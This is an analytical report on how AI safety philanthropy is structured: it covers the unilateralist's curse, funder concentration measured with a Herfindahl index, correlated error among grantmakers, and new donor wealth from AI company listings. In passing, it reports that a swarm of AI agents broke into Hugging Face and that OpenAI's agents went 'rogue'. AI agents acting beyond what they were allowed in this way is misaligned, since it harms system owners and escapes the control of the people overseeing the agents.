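# One dominant funder or many independent ones: how AI safety money should be decided

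## The two errors and the people who fund AI safety

AI safety is the research, testing and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropy pays for much of the work done outside the AI companies, and a few foundations, funds and rich individuals decide where most of that money goes. The field's funding structure is the number of these funders, their relative size and their powers over one another. It matters because grantmakers can make two errors, funding projects that do harm and leaving good projects without money.

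### One project before five funders, and before one

Suppose a team asks for $400,000 to build and publish a test of how well AI models break into computer networks. The team expects the test to give governments early warning. A sceptic replies that criminals and careless companies will use it to train better attackers. Suppose also that the sceptic is right, and the project's true value is −1 on a scale where zero means no effect on the common good. Nobody deciding on a real grant could know this. A *harmful project* is one, like this, whose true effect on the common good is negative, whatever its backers believe.

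Five *funders*, people or bodies that can each decide alone to pay for a project, read the proposal. They mean well and work separately, and they estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average, −0.94, is almost exactly right, but each funder acts on their own estimate. A funder pays for a project only if its estimated value exceeds that funder's *funding bar*. If all five bars are zero, the fifth funder pays the $400,000, and the other four cannot stop her.

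If one funder held all the money in the field and his estimate for the same proposal was also +0.3, he would fund it, and the harm would be the same.

Funding a harmful project is a *wrong approval*, and each field has now had one. In the field of five, it happened through *unilateral action*, meaning that one of several people able to act went ahead on her own judgment, here against everyone else's. In the field of one, there was nobody else to disagree. Concentration is still safer for this single proposal, because a lone funder picked at random from the five readers would reject it four times out of five.

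The lone funder looks worse over many proposals. Suppose he overrated the test because he believes that publishing dangerous findings nearly always helps defenders more than attackers. He will apply the same belief to later proposals. This is *correlated error*, meaning mistakes that several decisions or several funders share because they have a common cause. Separate funders can make correlated errors too, since all five could have picked up the same belief from the same adviser or widely read essay.

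A lone funder can also make a *wrong refusal*, which leaves a good project without any funder. If every sign in the example is reversed, the project's true value is +1 and the five estimates range from +2.1 down to −0.3. Four of the five readers would now pay for the project, but if the lone funder is the one who estimates −0.3, it gets no money. Real fields seldom have only one funder, but a *dominant funder*, one so large that most grantees could not replace its money if it withdrew, can often produce the same result with a single refusal.

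### Why a remedy for one error feeds the other

When any funder can act alone, the highest estimate of a project's value determines whether it goes ahead. Adding another funder can raise that estimate but cannot lower it. This is true for both good and harmful projects, so each additional independent funder makes wrong refusals rarer and wrong approvals more common.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term *unilateralist's curse* for the tendency of harmful projects to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone. The most optimistic actor's estimate then decides whether the project happens. Their model needs neither greed nor a general bias towards optimism, since the errors are random and as often too low as too high. They contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem,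 which applies to groups whose members are each more often right than wrong and err independently. As such a group grows, its average judgment gets closer to the truth, while its highest estimate rises further above it.

Their plainest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits into the country, and in 1859 Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, believing that a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

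Giving every funder a *veto*, the power to stop a project that others would pay for, does not solve the problem. The funder with the lowest estimate of a project's value then decides whether it goes ahead, and adding funders can only lower that lowest estimate, so good projects get blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Between the two extremes are other *approval rules*, which set how many funders must agree before anyone pays.

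An extra funder makes both good and harmful projects more likely to be funded, but the two effects need not be equal in size. Bostrom and colleagues see little risk of good projects being missed, because with five independent judges somebody will very probably take up a good initiative even if one or two are too cautious. If so, the first few funders prevent most wrong refusals, and later ones mostly add chances for a harmful project to be funded. But this depends heavily on the funders being independent. Funders who share a blind spot behave more like a single funder. They can all miss the same good project, but they are also less likely to include one enthusiast who backs a harmful one.

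### What the money buys, and why donors supply it

AI safety grants differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. Near the top, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse how a swarm of AI agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Near the bottom, EA Funds, a grantmaker that pools donations, estimates that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs.

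The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommended grants in the middle of the range. It recommended $204,000 for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which measures what AI models can do, and $639,000 for MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field. It also recommended $520,000 for a journalism fellowship, $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University, and $1,083,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute.

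Little of this looks dangerous, and most of it probably isn't, but it can be hard to tell whether a grant in this field did good or harm, even years later. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when the organisation professed a strict focus on safety. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether backing OpenAI early made the world safer or sped up a race.

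The usual argument for relying on donors is about companies' incentives. A company that makes its models more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. Coefficient Giving (2025) concludes that competing firms will invest too little in safety and security. Governments could make up the difference, and several, including those of the US and UK, have set up AI safety institutes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that these institutes have struggled to keep their staff, that government will move more slowly than donors can, and that one does not necessarily want companies to regulate themselves.

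Berger runs the largest donor organisation in the field, which is a reason for some caution about his view of donors' importance. His narrower claim, that a group like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, is harder to dispute because Coefficient helped to start Redwood and still finances it. The incentive argument also does not depend on who makes it. It supports outside funding for safety work, but it does not show how many funders there should be.

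### The funders since 2015

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. It began funding AI safety in 2015, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others made grants in the area. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time its managers decided in 2026 to close it, and EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise large donors, and it now also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It estimates that its 2026 rounds, which also cover causes such as climate change and animal welfare,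 will total $20–40 million.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion (Blockworks, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). It ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026, it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*).

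Only part of that last figure is for AI safety. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the billion covers disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". AI resilience includes the safety of AI models (independent testing, industry standards and basic research), biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

### Whose money, whose advice, whose decision

A list of names like this one can mislead readers about the number of independent funders, because each name covers three roles: owning the money, advising on its use, and deciding where it goes.

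At the Survival and Flourishing Fund the roles are unusually visible. In the 2024 round twelve recommenders assessed the applications, while Tallinn set how far to defer to each of them and could make final adjustments himself. By the definition used here that is one funder with twelve advisers. Advice can carry a grant a long way all the same. The recommenders sat on three panels, and the whole $296,000 for the Basis Research Institute came from a single panel; the other two put it at zero. (A zero need not mean that a panel thought the institute harmful. It may simply have had better uses for its budget.)

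Another group has more freedom than the recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes about twenty volunteers who make early grants from individual budgets totaling about $10 million. They are close to being *regrantors*, people who receive a budget from a larger funder and are free to make grants from it. The FTX Future Fund had tried regranting in 2022 because, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, large funders do not always know of the best opportunities. Its first 21 regrantors typically had budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, and all the money came from one fortune.

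Coefficient Giving's role changes with the donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes it as having directed Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, so it comes close to deciding how their money is spent. For donors who want to choose grants themselves, it only advises, by drawing up lists of options. The OpenAI Foundation both owns its money and decides where it goes, and it also controls a company whose models are the subject of the safety grants.

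Many donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, and a few managers decided how to spend the money. But the managers were less free than a donor might have assumed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a fund manager admits to having gradually narrowed the range of grants under consideration to fit the legal and operational limits of the charity that housed the fund.

Whether to count deciders, owners or advisers depends on the danger. The unilateralist's curse grows with the number of deciders, so 21 regrantors with one patron can suffer from it in full. The danger that a field loses all its money at once depends on the owners. A shared adviser can make people less independent even if they own their money and make their decisions separately. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which the Long-Term Future Fund is spending part of its remaining balance, is a case to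 watch. Tallinn, Moskovitz and several other donors take part. Evaluators rank the projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow, so donors who choose the same evaluator will tend to make the same mistakes.

### The choice that new money forces

The number of people whose money funds AI safety may soon rise sharply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledges are not specifically for AI safety, and many employees, who are also potential donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

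Having more funders would not automatically make them independent of one another. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a founder of the regranting platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so that a crash in AI valuations would hit old and new funders together. One commenter replied that the loss might matter less than it seems, since safety funding would be much less valuable if AI had stalled.

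If new donors each make their own grants, the field gains fresh judgment and a wider spread of bets, but a harmful project has more chances to find a funder who believes in it. If they give their money to the largest existing funder instead, a harmful project has fewer such chances, but a good project that this funder misjudges also has fewer places to get a second opinion. The question for donors and their advisers is which structure keeps independent judgment and varied bets while still stopping harmful projects. The answer depends on how often funders misjudge projects, how much their mistakes overlap, and how much worse it is to fund a harmful project than to miss a good one.

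## How to measure concentration and independence among funders

A field with a dozen funders may still depend on one of them, while a field with one very large funder may still have a good deal of independent judgment around it. To tell these cases apart, a donor needs to know how unequal the funders are in size, whether grantees could survive losing the largest, how much the funders' mistakes overlap, and whether their fortunes rise and fall together. Donors can answer the first question fairly well from published figures. The other three take more investigation, and the answers have wider margins of error.

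### Shares of the money

Economists use the *Herfindahl index* to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works as well for grants. Divide each funder's giving by the total to get its share, square every share, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when a single funder gives everything, and it falls towards zero as the money spreads. Its inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number of funders*, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration as the real ones.

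If each of the five readers of the $400,000 proposal controls a fifth of the field's money, H is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If one controls 80% and the others 5% each, H is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, and the effective number drops to 1.5. Any of the five could still pay for the test, so the danger of unilateral action is the same in both cases, but in the second, one person's judgment directs 80% of the field's money instead of 20%.

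The best public data for the real calculation are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose 1 November edition lists 13 funders. Some have not yet appeared in this report. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from donors in several countries. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) fills urgent gaps on behalf of several donors. Schmidt Sciences distributes money from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and began making grants at scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister.

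| Funder | Gave in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Share of 2026 total | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% | no |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% | no |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 5.4% | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% | yes |
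| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | yes |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 2.2% | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1.1% | no |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | 0.5% | yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 0.4% | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% | yes |

In 2025 the listed funders gave $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. H, the sum of the funders' squared shares, was 0.54, so the effective number of funders (1/H) was 1.85. For 2026 the expected total is $1,852 million. Coefficient's squared share is 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation's is 0.018, Longview's is 0.012, and the other ten funders' add up to 0.008. That makes H 0.330 and the effective number 3.0.

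Squaring the shares gives small funders almost no weight. If the largest funder's share is s, the effective number of funders cannot exceed 1/s², no matter how many others there are. With s at 54%, the limit is 3.4. Manifund also runs a database, Trace, that lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, and adding several hundred more of the same size would hardly change the effective number. It would change substantially only if a large new funder appeared or Coefficient became smaller.

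The rise from 1.85 to 3.0 is uncertain because Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and the largest are among the least certain. The $1 billion for Coefficient is its 2026 allocation to all catastrophic risks, not only AI. By mid-October, its public database showed $287 million of 2026 grants from the two relevant funds. The database omits $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Including these grants brings the traceable total to about $527 million. If that were Coefficient's total for the year, its share would be 38% and the effective number 4.7.

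Other uncertain figures could lower the effective number. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down; in 2025 it directed a little over $75 million across all its causes. With the OpenAI Foundation at $130 million, Longview at $75 million and Coefficient still at $1 billion, the effective number is 2.5. The best estimate for 2026 is therefore about three, but it could be as low as 2.5 or as high as nearly five.

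The table also counts some money twice, since Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million and BlueDot makes its own grants. AISTOF gives partly through Manifund's platform and supplied $2.8 million of the $7 million that had passed through the platform by November. This overlap greatly affects a count of funders but has little effect on the index, because nearly all of it is among small funders.

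Sorting the money by owner makes little difference either. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 and paid $29 million of the $63 million. He also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn promised $10 million. Crediting these sums to Moskovitz and Tallinn, and counting Coefficient's whole row as Moskovitz's, lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.9.

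Funding looks less concentrated when measured by the number of grant decisions instead of dollars. Five of the funders have a usable count of grants for 2025: Coefficient made 232, Manifund 144, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 88, Schmidt Sciences 27 and the Long-Term Future Fund 20. The effective number of funders among these five is 1.3 by money and 3.1 by number of grants. In the first ten months of 2026, BlueDot made more than 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000, with well under 1% of the money, while Coefficient's database showed 88 grants.

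Some rows also include many people who can each decide on grants. Manifund now says the Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 early-grant volunteers, with $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons gives certain people a budget for immediate grants that they can make on their own. Shares of money are the right measure for a project that needs $30 million, but a harmful project that needs $20,000 can seek it from far more than three people, even though the effective number of funders is three.

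### Whether a grantee could replace the largest funder

The effective number of funders doesn't show a particular grantee's position. Two fields could have the same index of 0.33 even if every grantee in one had four funders and every grantee in the other relied on a single grant. By definition, whether a funder is dominant depends on whether most grantees could replace its money, so the test has to start with grantees.

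Suppose a research group spends $6 million a year and gets $4 million of it from the field's largest funder. Its director checks which other funders are big enough, support this sort of work, are acceptable under the group's own rules, and would decide before its reserves run out. If the funders that meet all four conditions could plausibly give $1 million more between them, the group has a replacement gap of $3 million, half its budget, and would have to close or shrink beyond recognition if the largest funder withdrew. An adviser who repeats this for 20 or 30 grantees can say what proportion of them the largest funder dominates, which is far more informative than that funder's share of total funding.

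Nobody has published such a survey for AI safety, but individual cases show what the results might look like. Coefficient's single grant of $25.6 million is 36% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. Losing that would hurt BlueDot, but it would probably survive. Redwood's newer grant is at least $35 million a year. To replace it, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend more than half of a main round that it actually spread over 115 grants. Resolution's $160 million is more than any funder in the table expects to give in total in 2026, except Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

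A list of funders can make an organisation look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund backed by an industry body. Having five supporters may make FAR.AI less dependent on any one of them. But if one supplied $25 million and the others shared the remainder, FAR.AI would be about as exposed as an organisation with one backer. An adviser therefore needs to ask how much each funder gave.

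Only six of the 13 funders take general applications, and together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. The others mostly find grantees through their own research, advisers or occasional calls for proposals. Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals it receives, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A group that loses Coefficient's support can therefore apply directly to funders that provide a small share of the money, but usually has to wait for the others to contact it or issue a call for proposals.

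Some grantees cannot accept the replacement money they are offered. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) takes no money from AI companies, from their executives or from people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. (Transformer, a publication about AI, names Coefficient as its primary funder.) The rule protects METR's credibility because METR tests the companies' models, but it also excludes some of the new money that might replace an old funder's.

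Funders who share a process can also withdraw support at the same time. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation for one researcher after he made public statements that it found objectionable, and it announced that the round's funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, would not pay what remained. A grantee who had counted these two fortunes as separate sources would have lost both at once.

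### How much of the judgment is shared

To put a number on correlated error among funders with separate money, suppose that n of them estimate a project's value, that they are equally reliable, and that any two of their errors correlate at r. An r of 0 means that one funder's error gives no hint of another's, and an r of 1 means that they always err identically. If each error has variance σ², the average of the n estimates has an error variance of

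σ² × (1 + (n−1)r) / n.

An average over m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the n correlated ones amount:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for experts in general and showed that dependence can severely limit the value of consulting more of them.

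| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 judges count as | 20 judges count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the five readers of the network-attack proposal had correlated errors at r = 0.5, their average would be less reliable than that of two readers with independent errors. Adding 15 more readers from the same circle would barely improve it. Adding one reader from outside the circle, with errors unrelated to theirs, would improve it more than adding all 15.

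The formula assumes that everyone's judgment has equal weight, which is wrong for a field with a dominant funder. If each funder's estimate is weighted by its money, the effective number becomes 1/(r + (1−r)H), where H is the Herfindahl index and r is the correlation. With H at 0.33, as in the 2026 expectations, the effective number is 3.0 if r is 0, 2.2 if r is 0.2, and 1.5 if r is 0.5. These values of r are illustrations, because nobody has measured it for AI safety funders. Both formulas describe the effect of averaging estimates, so the danger from unilateral action needs a separate calculation.

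Since r is unknown, the practical approach is to look for its likely causes. Shared donors, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, are the easiest cause to find.

Advisers' roles overlap as well. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both among the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons. FAR.AI lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers and belongs to a panel of nine organisations that gives the fund non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

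Large donors also give much of their money on the basis of one organisation's research, Coefficient's. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that Coefficient's research and recommendations were always meant for other donors too. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that Longview and Coefficient had both evaluated Forethought, a research non-profit, and were recommending it to donors in their networks. The two assessments may have been independent, but a donor who hears of Forethought from both should find out whether either team had read the other's assessment before counting them as two.

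People carry their views from job to job. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The foundation had earlier hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and Smith quotes Alexander Berger saying that the two organisations continue to compare notes in that area. This is sensible for each of them, but it also makes their errors more alike.

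Worldview is harder to measure and probably matters most. Effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, shaped Coefficient's early staff and much of the AI safety field. Transformer points out that the staff of many independent organisations share an outlook with the Anthropic employees who may soon fund them. People with a shared outlook can disagree about details and still overlook the same problems.

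None of this means that r is close to 1. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, and Astralis on Asia and Europe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its "Freedom" track, one of three with separate recommenders in 2026, to distribute $2–4 million, but it ended up at $31 million, the largest of the three. The size of that error suggests that funders do not all think alike.

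### What reviewer agreement can and cannot tell

One way to estimate r is to give several funders the same proposals and see how far they agree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues did something close to this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), which re-created the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Forty-three reviewers rated and criticised 25 real cancer-research applications, with a few reviewers for each. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different ones. Reviewers also disagreed on how a given number of weaknesses should affect the score.

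All 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the reviewers were trying to rank proposals that others had already judged good. This result therefore may not mean that grant review is a lottery. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined this problem in *When zero may not be zero*, using real scores for the full range of proposals at the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and found agreement above 0.6. When they kept only the best-rated proposals, the estimate often fell to zero. They also showed that with few reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be zero even when the true figure is higher.

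A little algebra shows why agreement is so hard to interpret. Let T be the variance of the projects' true values and E the variance of each funder's error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the correlation between two funders' scores is

(T + rE) / (T + E).

If the scores correlate at 0.5, the scores alone can't show whether the funders are detecting real differences between projects or making the same errors. For example, T could equal E and r could be 0, which would mean that the projects differ in quality and the funders see part of the difference but err independently. Or T could be 0 and r could be 0.5, which would mean that the projects are all equally good and the funders' scores correlate only because their errors do.

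Low agreement is just as ambiguous. It rules out a large shared error, which funders may take as a good sign about their independence, but they may simply be guessing. Suppose T is 1, E is 9 and r is 0, so that the scores correlate at only 0.1. The average of five such judges has an error variance of 1.8, nearly twice the real spread among the projects, so it is not much use even though their errors are fully independent. If each judge could fund projects alone, the results would be worse still, because noisier estimates strengthen the unilateralist's curse.

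To estimate r itself, an adviser needs to compare the funders' scores with something closer to the truth. Funders could privately score about 30 old proposals whose results are now known, leaving out any they remember, and the adviser could then correlate their errors. The estimate will be rough, because 30 proposals is a small sample and people will disagree about the results. An easier check is to add a few competent outsiders, such as network-security professionals for a proposal like the $400,000 test, and see whether the funders agree with one another much more than with the outsiders. If they do, the cause is either shared expertise or shared error, and the adviser can investigate which by examining the proposals on which the two groups differ most.

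Timing matters too, because funders who see one another's estimates before forming their own will look more certain than they should. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw nothing between rounds, the group's average, or everyone's answers. When they had information about others' answers, their own answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group's collective error did not reliably shrink.

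Later work has qualified this conclusion. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the typical student's answer got closer to the truth, which is what matters to someone who will act on one person's estimate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran online experiments with 1,360 people and varied who could see whose answers. The group average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because people with worse first answers revised them more. When everyone could see one central person's answers, the group moved towards that person's view, whether it was right or wrong.

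A field in which smaller funders watch what Coefficient does resembles the network with one central person, though answering quiz questions with known answers is very different from judging whether an AI project will do harm. A small donor learns something when Coefficient declines a project, but ten small donors who all defer to Coefficient don't add a second opinion. They can keep most of the benefit by writing down their own estimates before they learn what Coefficient decided.

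### Wealth from the same few companies

A count of funders in 2026 may be out of date by 2028, because a lot of new money is coming from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public in late 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in September in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that OpenAI has cut the target valuation for its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

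Estimates made before the listings assumed that both would go ahead. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the future charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. Most of that will go to causes other than AI safety, but one-twentieth of it would equal the total that the 13 funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

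How one-twentieth would change the effective number depends on who decides how to spend it. If it arrives through 20 new funders of equal size and the existing ones stay as they are, H falls to 0.095 and the effective number rises from 3.0 to 10.5. If all 20 donors give their money to Coefficient instead, Coefficient controls 77% of the field's funding and the effective number falls to 1.7. Shared judgment reduces the gain from adding 20 funders. With errors correlated at 0.5, the combined formula gives the field the equivalent of 1.8 independent judges, up from 1.5 today.

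Many more than 20 people could decide where the money goes. Pollard reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half take part in its programme for donating shares. That makes more than 2,500 people who could each choose grants. Most have demanding jobs, though, and many may follow a few advisers. Transformer lists Coefficient, Longview and Astralis among the organisations ready to advise them. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and Pollard reports that he saw a great deal of room for other organisations.

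However many people decide how to give the money, their budgets all depend on Anthropic's share price. Canelakes follows an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that adds up the shares in Anthropic's own charitable fund, those that employees have pledged, and the company's match of up to three shares for each one an employee gives. The total was about $156 billion on the first day of trading, when the shares were at about $95. Two trading days later, the shares closed at $87.64 and the total was $144 billion. The value of the founders' pledge, which the estimate leaves out, also changes with the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it in October at the last private share price. The listing raised it to $112 billion a few weeks later.

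When Anthropic's share price rises, the company's own fund can grow even faster. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the price rose by half from that baseline and the board added the full amount, the fund's value would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 7/5, or 2.1. AI safety groups may receive little of this money. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research inside the company, and it has mentioned large gifts to traditional charities and payments to particular populations as possible uses for the fund.

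The formula for correlated judges also works for budgets. Ten donors who each hold $1 billion of Anthropic shares have budgets that correlate at 1, so against a fall in the share price they count as one donor with $10 billion. Each donor's exposure ends when they sell. The founders may have to wait longer than the employees to sell, up to a year from the listing. Their pledges are also not legally binding and are described as revocable in the company's prospectus. A grantee who wants to know how much of this money would survive a crash should count only what donors have already converted into cash or other assets, which was a small part of the total at the end of November 2026.

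TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the concern that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the case for checking them grows. That depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalls, losing the money would matter less, as the commenter who replied to Chen argued. If the cause is a serious accident, or a price war among companies whose models keep improving, the work will lose its funding while remaining as urgent as ever.

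The shares of different AI companies may not move together, either. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, rose by about 6%. One day is weak evidence, but it is a reason to treat donors who hold shares in two companies as somewhat more independent than donors who all hold shares in one.

Donors with the same employer also share an outlook. Transformer quotes a prediction that people in the industry will hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them", and suggests that groups campaigning to pause AI development are unlikely to get much money from them. The staff could well be right that such groups do harm, but 2,500 donors whose savings and friendships are tied to one AI company are a poor check on one another's view of it.

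Existing funders have tried to cut these ties to varying degrees. Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient said that shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies would by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. That removes a motive for favouring those companies. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and it draws on more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Astralis expects to supply only about 5% of the field's money in 2026, but a dollar from Astralis would protect a grantee with a large Anthropic-funded budget more than another dollar of Anthropic wealth would.

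## How to estimate the risk that one of many funders backs a harmful project

The chance that a harmful project finds a backer depends on how many funders could fund it, how large their errors tend to be when they estimate its value, and how correlated those errors are. A donor can roughly estimate all three and calculate the probability with a one-line formula. The formula fits some grants well and others hardly at all, so the donor also has to check which kind of grant they are considering.

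### The chance that at least one funder approves

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a project whose true value, V, nobody knows. Each of N funders makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, and in the paper's worked case they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A funder is willing to pay if its estimate is above zero.

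The $400,000 network-attack test has a V of −1, so a funder will approve it only if their error is greater than +1. On this bell curve that happens 15.9% of the time. Call this chance p. The project goes without money only if all N funders refuse it, and because the errors are independent, the chance of that is (1−p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one funder approves is what remains:

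P = 1 − (1−p)^N

P is 29% with two funders, 57.8% with five, and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four, rounding up slightly from 49.9%.

Five funders with the same ability as the readers in the example would pay for the test more often than not, so those readers were not unusually careless. The largest of five such errors averages +1.16, so the highest estimate of the test averages +0.16. The reader who funded it estimated +0.3.

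To apply the formula to a real proposal, an adviser should count in N only the funders who would see the proposal, could afford it and would consider that kind of work. For a $400,000 project, N could be large, since each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 40 or so early-grant volunteers has about that much to give. For a grant the size of Resolution's $160 million, N is at most three, which gives a risk of 40%. N also rises each time an applicant asks again after a refusal.

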